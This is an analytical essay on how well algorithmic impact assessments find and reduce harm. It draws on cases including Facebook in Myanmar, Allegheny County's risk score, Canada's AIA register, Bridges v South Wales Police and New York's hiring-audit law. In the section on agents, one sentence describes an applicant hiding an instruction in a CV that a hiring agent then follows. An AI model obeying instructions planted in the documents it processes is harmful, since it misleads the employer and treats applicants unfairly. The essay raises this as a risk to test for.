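BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) groups Facebook's effects by the human right affected and lists security first. One security risk is that hate speech "may be posted on the Facebook platform, but not discovered and removed". BSR judged the consequences severe because lives were at stake, and the likelihood high because this had happened before and was still happening. It concluded that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to these risks and was only "linked" to them through its users.

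Metcalf and colleagues object that BSR recorded effects on rights in the abstract and left out what happened to people. They correctly say that it mentioned genocide only twice and the refugee crisis not at all. BSR uses the word "genocide" once when praising Facebook for removing military officials' accounts, and once when suggesting telling victims about ways to get justice. Its main text names the Rohingya twice, as a minority denied citizenship and as a target of hostile posts, but its percentage breakdown of the country's ethnic groups omits them. BSR reports that UN investigators had found evidence of serious crimes, but doesn't mention that hundreds of thousands of people had fled.

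BSR did describe harm to actual people, so the broader complaint that it didn't goes too far. It reported that people stole women's photographs and posted them in pornographic groups with the women's contact details. It also described death threats, activists who had stopped speaking freely, and phone-shop owners who set up customers' accounts and then used the passwords to extort money. These passages are close to what people experienced, probably because BSR asked them. But BSR reports no visit to the camps in Bangladesh. It kept its interviewees' identities confidential for their safety, so outsiders can't tell whether any were Rohingya.

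In BSR's defence, it said that it was not on a fact-finding mission about human rights violations, and it referred readers to the findings of the mission the UN had sent. It also said that its list of risks was about the future. BSR had five months and 60 interviews, and could reasonably leave a criminal investigation to others.

That defence doesn't cover the finding that Facebook was only "linked" to the harm. Under the UN principles that BSR applied, a company that contributes to a harm should help to remedy it, but a company that is linked to one doesn't have to provide the remedy itself. The finding therefore mattered a great deal to the refugees, and BSR supported it with little more than a general point about internet companies. BSR also recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spread on its platform. It would have needed that research to rule out a contribution, because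 Facebook's software ranks the posts that people see. Local organisations had been raising concerns since 2012, yet in August 2018 Facebook had 60 Myanmar-language experts reviewing posts for about 20 million users.

Some of the public discussion made the assessment sound more critical of Facebook than it was. Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, wrote on Facebook's behalf that BSR had concluded the company wasn't "doing enough" before 2018. BSR mostly attributed that view to the people it interviewed and to Facebook itself, and it warned against overestimating Facebook's link to the violations. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) noted that the findings differed from the mea culpa news outlets had reported. Metcalf and colleagues partly credit the assessment for the removal of the military accounts, but Facebook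 removed them in August, before BSR had finished. BSR's staff may have influenced the decision in conversation, though BSR doesn't claim they did.

The statistics on hate speech also measured the harm only indirectly. BSR repeated Facebook's figure that it had proactively found 52% of the hate speech it removed in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% at the end of 2017. This is a share of what Facebook removed, not of what people posted. If users posted 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removed 100, 52 of which it had found itself, it could report 52% while 900 messages stayed up. Facebook (2018) later announced that it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in the third quarter, but that count doesn't show how much hate speech remained either.

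### Predicting reports of abuse in Allegheny County

BSR chose its categories after the violence, but the designers of Allegheny County's risk score for call screeners had to choose a stand-in for harm before they could build the tool. Nobody has a complete record of which children suffer abuse, so the designers had the tool predict two things that agencies do record. It predicted how likely someone was to report the child again if screeners dismissed a report, and how likely the county was to place the child in foster care if they investigated.

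Metcalf and colleagues recount Virginia Eubanks's point that neither outcome is abuse. One depends on who makes reports, and the other is a decision by the authorities. A child whom nobody reports can suffer badly without counting as a case. Eubanks also argues that the definition of maltreatment is the largest source of racial bias in the system, because the tool uses records from an unfair system to predict what that system will do next.

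Suppose screeners dismiss reports about 1,000 children in each of two neighbourhoods, and 50 of the children in each later suffer serious abuse. Families in the poorer neighbourhood deal more often with public clinics and benefits offices, whose staff report what they see.

| | Poorer neighbourhood | Richer neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Children in dismissed reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later abused | 50 | 50 |
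| Abused and reported again | 30 | 10 |
| Not abused but reported again | 60 | 10 |
| All children reported again | 90 | 20 |

A tool trained on these records would accurately predict that children in the poorer neighbourhood are 4.5 times as likely to be reported again. A test against later reports would confirm the prediction, even though children in both neighbourhoods are equally likely to suffer abuse. Screeners who relied on the tool would investigate more innocent families in the poorer neighbourhood and overlook more abused children in the other.

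The tool has a reasonable defence. Repeated reports are often a sign of danger, and screeners without a score would still use the same agencies' records. The county also didn't show its investigators the scores, so a high score couldn't directly sway their findings. This removes one source of circularity but leaves the bias in who gets reported. The Stanford evaluation's reassuring results on race are about what changed when the tool was introduced. They don't address Eubanks's objection to the records, which were used both before and after.

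No law required the county to carry out an AIA, so the case can't show that one would have missed the problem. It does show that an assessor should check how a tool measures harm. An assessor who accepted "reported again" as the measure would have judged the tool by its own standard and approved it. A better check would compare the scores with records the child welfare system didn't create, such as hospital admissions for injuries, though these also leave out children whom nobody takes to hospital.

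### Harm from a system that works

Even a perfect measure of error would capture only part of the harm, because a system can also hurt people by working as intended. Data & Society calls this the specification dilemma.

Face recognition errors have led to wrongful arrests, kept residents out of their own apartment buildings and locked workers out of the platforms where they earn a living. An error rate doesn't measure the consequences of a wrongful arrest, such as hours of interrogation, time in jail and a damaged reputation.

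Facial recognition can also cause harm when it identifies people correctly. A stalker can photograph a stranger and learn her name. Police often use the technology in minority communities that have already lived under heavy surveillance, and more accurate matching lets police watch them more closely.

Suppose police scan 10,000 people at a peaceful march, of whom 2,000 are in their database. The old software correctly identifies 1,400 of the 2,000 and wrongly matches 80 of the other 8,000. An upgrade correctly identifies 1,980 and wrongly matches 8. An accuracy test would show that both figures improved, and the 72 people spared a false match are better off. But the police can now name 580 more people who did nothing except attend a march. Whether that is a harm depends on what the police may do with the names, which an accuracy test does not measure.

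An assessor can deal with this by asking what would happen if the system worked perfectly. Asking takes little effort, and it would have helped the benefits office that considered buying lie-detection software. But its usefulness still depends on how well the assessor can imagine the answer.

### Students with three templates

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested whether a template helps people imagine harms. The study divided 38 students from a university course on AI and society into teams of three or four. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative. In an 80-minute class in March 2023, each team worked on one of three templates: Canada's questionnaire, one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that users could adapt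 to any purpose, and half assessed a version that interviewed job applicants.

The students answered the same questions before and after. Half of them changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Some raised issues that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses among people who would never use the product. More students suggested concrete remedies than before. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale.

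The harms the students noticed depended on the questions in their template. The five students who listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards had all used Microsoft's template, which prompted them to consider it. Several who used the American template, the only one with a question about under-18s, worried about children. A template can therefore make people notice a harm they would have missed, but they may also overlook harms it leaves out. One student who used the Canadian questionnaire complained that no question had made the team think about accessibility or about which groups the system might harm most. Canada has since added questions on accessibility.

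This was a sensible early test. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe the numbers as suggestive. Every team used a template, so there was no comparison with students who only discussed the product for the same length of time, who might also have become more concerned. The products were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the harms students listed were the ones people would suffer.

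### How professionals judge risks to people

Professionals have advantages the students lacked, including experience, real systems and time. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 people who carry out, review or advise on privacy and data protection assessments. The participants worked in 17 countries, mostly in Europe, and included lawyers, consultants, engineers and data protection officers. The interviews were by video between February and April 2025 and usually lasted about an hour.

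Few of these professionals regularly heard from the people whose data was at stake. Of the 21 who discussed the subject, 11 said such people were rarely or never involved, and five said they did involve them. Some blamed cost or confidentiality, and one said clients saw no reason to consult the people affected. Six consulted employee councils, which makes sense when a system monitors staff but helps little when it affects customers.

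Without those conversations, assessors relied heavily on their own judgement. Half of the 22 who explained how they identified risks used brainstorming, discussion or professional experience. Seven looked for possible harms to individuals, one of them using a published classification of privacy harms. Five worked from protection goals or GDPR principles.

Measuring the risks was harder. Some participants rated impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, despite the blind spot that Gasiola and colleagues found in that method. Others used words such as "high" and "medium", or asked what the worst case would be. One participant who combined numbers and words admitted that the scoring was subjective in practice, and another doubted that the numbers were meaningfully precise. A third said that an assessor can't sensibly subtract harms from benefits, because the two fall on different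 people.

Many also had no firm way to tell a good assessment from a bad one. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit quality criterion, and nine judged an assessment partly by whether it was complete. But a complete form can contain wrong answers, and one participant said it was very hard to know how accurate the answers were without testing the system. Mistakes can also happen before the assessment starts. If the screening form asks only whether a project uses "personal data", a manager may answer no but would have answered yes if asked about names or fingerprints.

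Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and then through referrals, so the percentages don't represent the whole profession. But people who give up an hour to discuss privacy assessments are probably more conscientious than average, so if even they rarely consult affected people, other assessors are unlikely to do so more often. The study is weaker evidence about missed harms because it relied on the assessors' own accounts.

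### Systems that change after the assessment

Everything so far assumes that the system people use is the one somebody assessed. Six of the professionals said organisations don't review their assessments after completing them. One explained that clients think they have finished and forget about the document. Those who gave a timetable for reviews most often said yearly.

A year is a long time between reviews of software that changes every month. A harmful update that arrives at a random time between reviews will run for half the interval, on average, before anyone looks. Suppose an update to the hiring filter causes ten extra wrongful rejections a month. About 60 more people would be wrongly rejected before the next annual review, or about 15 if reviews were quarterly. Reviewing after each significant change would be better still, and nine participants described reviews triggered by changes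 such as a new supplier. But an employer can act on a trigger only if it notices the change, and a vendor may update its model without telling anyone.

The same software can also cause different harms when it is reused for another purpose. If a landlord uses a bank's credit score to choose tenants, the bank's impact assessment does not cover who might become homeless. The landlord needs a new assessment but could reuse the technical description.

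General-purpose models are even harder to assess because they have no single use. In the classroom study, students assessing the adaptable chatbot found that parts of all three templates didn't seem to apply. One observed that the possible problems depended on which industry bought the product. Yet among students using the American and Microsoft templates, concern rose more for the adaptable chatbot than for the interviewing one. A template can evidently make people more worried without helping them say what might go wrong. Johnson and Heidari conclude that existing templates only suit systems with a well-defined use, and that general-purpose systems may need a new kind of assessment.

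Dividing the assessment between developers and deployers is probably the most workable approach. A developer can test a model for problems likely to matter in many settings, such as stereotyping or leaking private information. Each deployer then assesses its own use. This approach is weakest when a small deployer can't see the developer's tests, which is why the duties to pass on information matter so much.

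Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software, make even the deployer's use hard to define. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that traditional data governance developed around stable records, whereas generative and agentic systems continuously retrieve, infer, generate, remember and act on information. The paper distinguishes between predictions, recommendations, decisions and the execution of those decisions. It defines an agent's authority by the data the agent can reach, the inferences it may draw, the tools it can use and the actions it may take.

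This framework suggests that a change in an agent's authority is a better trigger for reassessment than a change in its software, though the framework is not evidence that such assessments work. Suppose an employer assesses an agent that summarises job applications, and six months later a manager lets it send rejection emails. The model and the stated purpose of "supporting recruitment" are unchanged, but the agent has gone from advising recruiters to rejecting applicants. An assessment tied to the agent's authority would then have to be reopened.

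Testing each step separately isn't enough either. If an agent handles an application in five steps, gets each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is

0.98^5 ≈ 90%.

Each step looks reliable, but nearly one application in ten contains a mistake. Steps can also fail together, for example if an applicant hides an instruction in a CV that the agent follows both when it ranks the candidates and when it writes to them. An assessor would have to test the whole sequence of steps, including what the agent does when somebody tries to mislead it.

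### Comparing predictions with what happened

The evidence suggests that assessors can find harms that their template covers or that people tell them about. They seem to do worse with harms to people they never meet, harms that agencies don't record, and harms that appear only after the system changes. But none of these studies systematically compares the harms that assessors listed with the harms people later suffered.

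Researchers could start with Canada's published assessments, choose systems that have run for two years, and interview the people affected, including some who never complained. The interviewers shouldn't read the assessments first, or they might find only the harms they expect. If people described 20 distinct harms and the department had identified 12 of them, its assessment would have found 60%. Checking how many predicted harms occurred is less informative, because a harm that never occurred could have been either a false alarm or prevented.

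The study would also need a second team to assess each system before launch, with the same information and time but without the official questionnaire. The questionnaire would have added very little if the second team identified 11 of the 20 harms, but it would be well worth using if that team identified only four.

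## Do assessments change what organisations do?

Suppose an assessor reports that the hiring filter wrongly rejects twice as many qualified women as men. The employer might file the report and carry on as before. Or it might make a change, such as loosening the cut-off or going back to its old recruiters. The change would help the women only if more of them then got jobs.

An assessment can produce paperwork, change a decision or reduce harm, and evidence of one effect isn't evidence of the others. Paperwork is easy to study because researchers can count it. Some evidence suggests that assessments change decisions, mostly from cases where somebody could go to court or an agency could withhold a permit. There is almost no evidence that AIAs have reduced harm, which may only mean that nobody has measured it.

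### Counting Canada's assessments

Canadian federal departments have had to publish AIAs since 2020, so by now there should be a good record. Joanna Redden of Western University spent two years building a database of automated tools that governments in Canada had used or tried. She worked from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. According to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, the database listed 303 tools in April 2024, 95% of them in federal agencies. The government's collection of published AIAs had 18 entries:

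18 ÷ 303 ≈ 6%.

*Bureaucratic Silences* cites a figure of 4% for the same number of tools. These low figures are not compliance rates, because the rules cover only AI with a direct impact on individuals or businesses, as a government spokesperson told reporters. For example, no one would expect an AIA for the machine learning that the Canadian Food Inspection Agency uses to track invasive plants and insects. The 18 assessments would amount to 60% compliance if the rules covered 30 of the 303 tools, but only 12% if they covered 150. Redden couldn't determine which was closer, because the records often omitted why an agency had introduced a tool or whether it was still in use.

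The Canadian government published its own register of AI systems on 28 November 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). According to the OECD, officials compiled it from existing sources, including AIAs and access-to-information requests, and described it as an early version for gathering feedback.

*Bureaucratic Silences*, an April 2026 study by four University of Toronto researchers, analysed every entry. It counted the systems by who used them, who had built them and whether they were running yet. The researchers then coded the descriptions for what officials had disclosed about the algorithm, the procedures around it and the judgement left to staff. One researcher did the first round of coding and the other three helped refine it. They didn't test any of the systems or watch anyone use them.

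| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Systems in the register | 409 |
| Federal bodies with at least one entry | 42, out of more than 200 |
| Systems designed for government employees | 86% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Use personal information | 21% |
| Don't specify their data | 24% |
| Built in-house | 43% |
| Built by outside vendors | 38% |

The 86% seems to support the government's explanation, but software that only staff use can still affect other people. One listed system answers civil servants' questions about travel expenses and has little need for an impact assessment. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, however, flags high-risk travellers and goods for its officers. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, and its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the flags.

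The researchers noticed few completed AIAs among the entries but gave no count of their own. They also couldn't find an entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to summarise visa applications. The immigration department says Chinook is an Excel-based tool and not AI. The rules could still require an AIA, since they cover software that gives an officer a summary, but Chinook may be old enough to be exempt.

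Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that departments' AIAs are meant to be on the government's open data portal, and that some are. She suggests linking to them from the register. I would go a little further and require departments to explain, in each entry without a link, why the system doesn't need an AIA. Researchers could then calculate a compliance rate, and departments would have to defend their exemptions in public. The government consulted on the next version of the register between January and March 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

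Consequences are hard to find for a department that doesn't publish its assessment. An office in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, helps departments answer it and oversees their compliance. Its guidance on the questionnaire explains how to publish an assessment but mentions no penalty for failing to.

### What happened to the visa system

A published assessment can still leave out a lot. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the AIA for software that sorts applications for visitor visas to Canada. Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. The department reported having procedures to test for bias, correct poor data and log the cases in which officers overrode the software. Many of the supporting documents aren't public, so a reader can learn that the department reports having a way to test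 for bias without learning what the tests found.

The system has some good safeguards. The software can find an applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone, and the officers who make the final decisions don't see its rules or its analysis. These safeguards may not be due to the AIA. The department began piloting the system in 2018, before the assessment rules took effect, and the published answers don't show whether officials changed anything because of the assessment.

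The effect of the peer review is easier to see. Reviewers from the National Research Council praised the department's model, a decision tree, for being simple and clear, but recommended experimenting with more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The review didn't change the system, but it got officials to give a reason for their choice, which is roughly what Selbst hoped assessments would do.

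Das and colleagues also collected more than 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, about 5% of which dealt specifically with visitor visas. The AIA had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". In the posts, applicants compared refusal letters and tried to guess how much money in the bank would have been enough. One saw the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once wondered whether to apply again before the baby came.

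These posts can't show that the software harmed anyone. The software can't refuse applications, delays have many causes, and people whose visas arrive on time have less reason to post. But the posts do suggest that waiting times are worth measuring. The department could publish them for each tier into which the software sorts applications, and compare them with waiting times before the pilots.

Some Canadian projects have ended, though apparently not because of an AIA. The Public Health Agency dropped a project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide, citing cost and "methodologies" among its reasons. A Department of National Defence programme that used AI to shortlist and assess job candidates ended in March 2021. CTV News doesn't mention an assessment in either case.

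This isn't strong evidence that AIAs never stop anything, because departments only have to publish the final assessment, just before launch. A team that answered the questions at the design stage, saw that its idea was bad and gave up would have nothing to publish. The most useful assessments could therefore be missing from the record. Departments could easily fix this by publishing a paragraph about each project they abandon.

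### Facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police paused its facial recognition system after a court found fault with the force's assessments. The system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Its cameras scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017, and again at a peaceful protest against the arms trade in March 2018. Bridges sued, lost in 2019 and won his appeal in August 2020.

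In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), Bridges won his Court of Appeal challenge to police use of facial recognition on three grounds. The inadequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA) was one of them, but not the main one. The judges first held that the police had interfered with the right to private life without a proper legal basis, because their policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges thought some of the criticism of the DPIA was unfair, since the police had openly stated in it that they meant to process as many faces as possible, and had discussed the right to private life. But the police had wrongly assumed that they were respecting that right, so the DPIA had "failed properly to assess the risks" and the measures that might reduce them.

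A more sceptical assessor, even one without technical expertise, might have prevented the breach by asking who chose the names on the watchlist and what rules they followed.

Bridges also won on the equality duty, which requires British public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had written an equality assessment in April 2017 and concluded that nothing needed further investigation. The lower court saw no firm evidence that the software was biased, and thought this part of the claim had "an air of unreality". The appeal judges disagreed. Bridges hadn't alleged that the software was biased, but they held that he didn't need to, because the police had a duty to find out whether it was and hadn't done enough to meet it.

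Bridges could win because of what the police had failed to check, whereas an American job applicant may have to prove discrimination by software she can't inspect.

The Court of Appeal did reject his argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because it considered the effect on him negligible and refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned. The court declared that the police had broken the law in three ways, but it didn't order them to stop scanning.

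South Wales Police paused their use of live facial recognition anyway. *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology* (Jacques, 2022) reported that the force would begin trials in Cardiff city centre in March 2022 to test for bias. In April 2023, more than two and a half years after the judgment, the National Physical Laboratory found that the police could avoid bias by using certain settings, and the force announced that it would resume regular use (*South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras*, ITV News, 2023).

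This is good evidence that enforcing a duty to assess can change decisions, though the judgment doesn't explain all of the change. After the ruling, the chief constable said his force had already commissioned academic work on bias in 2019, Professional Security reported. The lawsuit was under way by then and may have prompted the research, but the police may have wanted it regardless.

It is less clear how much harm the changes prevented. The new settings should spare some people a false match, but ITV News reports no comparison of false matches before and after. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites a rate of about one wrong match per 6,000 people. On a day when police scanned 30,000, that would be

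30,000 ÷ 6,000 = 5 people.

The group also objects to being watched at all, and better settings don't address that objection. The laboratory's report made it easier for the police to resume scanning.

The case depended on several things besides the assessments. Statutes required the police to assess the risks and to consider discrimination. Bridges knew the police had scanned him, and was willing to spend years in court. The judges had the power to declare the police's conduct unlawful, and the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, joined the case to criticise the DPIA. The parties agreed to pay their own costs, even though Bridges won. The 200 women whom the hiring filter wrongly rejected might have equally good legal arguments, but they don't know the filter exists.

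### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit rather than an AIA. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. The auditor compares how often each tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary online and notify candidates. The law doesn't require anyone to look for other harms, and the employer can keep using the tool however bad the results are. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

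About five months later, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as part of the study *Null Compliance* (2024). They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The students found no audit for 95% of employers, but the researchers explain why nobody can tell how many of these were breaking the law. Some employers don't use such tools. Others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it, or sent candidates a notice by email. The law also covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer is covered if it gives the software's score more weight than any other factor, but may not be if it gives the score slightly less. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer broke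 the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an audit that reveals discrimination could be evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit, so a lawyer might advise that breaking the law is less risky than publishing. This may help explain why nearly all the published audits cleared the four-fifths threshold, which the hiring filter would also clear.

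The city did little to change the employers' calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review in which the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". City staff had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the right department.

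Suppose the law covers 5,000 employers. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts all year. If the city checks 16 employers a year and notices one violation in 17, an employer that breaks the law can expect to pay at most

$547,500 × (16 ÷ 5,000) × (1 ÷ 17) ≈ $103 a year.

Hiring an auditor would almost certainly cost more than the expected penalty. The number of employers the law covers is a guess, but if it were 500, the expected penalty would still be only about $1,000.

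Enforcement may be improving. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies that the department now has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities, but this isn't yet evidence that anyone has paid a fine under the hiring law.

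The city isn't especially strict with its own agencies either. In August 2026 the comptroller's office reported that some of the agencies' AI risk assessments were still voluntary or consultative, and that the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used (City & State, 2026).

The hiring law may still have changed some decisions. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that some employers avoided the tools because of it. Whether this helped applicants depends on what the employers did instead. For example, the employer with the hiring filter could avoid an audit by returning to its old recruiters, but they wrongly rejected more women and more men than the filter does, so the law would have made things worse for both groups.

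No one knows how often this happens. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. The city could start by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a tool that the law covers. An employer could still lie, but it could no longer simply not say whether it uses one. Researchers could then compare hiring at employers that use the tools with hiring at those that don't.

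### Fifty years of environmental assessment

Advocates of AIAs often cite environmental assessment, which has a much longer record, as a success. In the late 1990s, officials were assessing the environmental effects of Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons centre, when commenters raised the danger of wildfire. They added an analysis of wildfire to the assessment, and the laboratory cleared trees and brush near vulnerable buildings, including some that held radioactive waste. A large fire swept across laboratory land in May 2000, and the stored waste did not burn. The assessment changed what the laboratory did and very probably reduced harm, though nobody can know whether the fire would otherwise have reached the waste.

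Stories like this are a poor guide to what usually happens, because supporters collect them. Matthew Cashmore and colleagues reviewed the international research in 2004 and found that environmental assessments had only a limited influence on whether projects got permission. More often, developers made modest changes to a design. A modest change can still matter a good deal if, for example, it moves a road away from a wetland.

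In the United States, assessments get much of their force from the threat of a lawsuit, but winning a lawsuit doesn't necessarily stop a project. After a court found the assessment for the Dakota Access oil pipeline inadequate in 2020, a judge ordered the company to shut the pipeline down. An appeals court overturned the shutdown, and the oil kept flowing while the government worked on a fuller assessment.

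The US Supreme Court made such challenges harder in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal transport board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after an assessment of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court had thrown out the approval, partly because it found that the board hadn't properly examined the effects of extra drilling in the basin and extra refining at the oil's destination. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, although three of the eight justices who took part gave narrower reasons.

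The majority told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about which effects to study and in how much detail. It held that the board didn't have to assess the drilling and refining, because these were separate projects. It also said that a flaw in an assessment isn't enough to cancel an approval unless the agency might have decided differently without the flaw. The justices fairly complained that under the old system, agencies wrote longer and longer documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, and projects stalled for years.

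The ruling weakens the case for Metcalf and colleagues' proposal to copy American environmental law. Under an AIA law with the same rules for judges, an applicant might sue because the assessment of the hiring filter ignored people with career breaks and the regulator accepted it anyway. The judge might decide that the regulator could reasonably leave them out. Even if the judge agreed with the applicant, the employer could keep using the filter unless the omission might have changed the regulator's decision. A judge might also let a regulator ignore what landlords do with a bank's credit score, on the grounds that somebody else is responsible for letting flats.

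The decision interprets one environmental statute, so legislators who write an AIA law can give judges different instructions. They could also let judges review more than the assessment itself. American environmental law requires agencies to study the damage a project will do but generally leaves them free to approve the project anyway. The judges in Cardiff's facial recognition case could go further because the police also had to respect a right to private life, which exists whether or not anyone writes an assessment. An AIA law could similarly set a minimum standard of the kind Selbst recommends, such as a maximum gap in error rates. An applicant could then win by showing that the hiring filter exceeded the maximum, however thorough the employer's assessment was.
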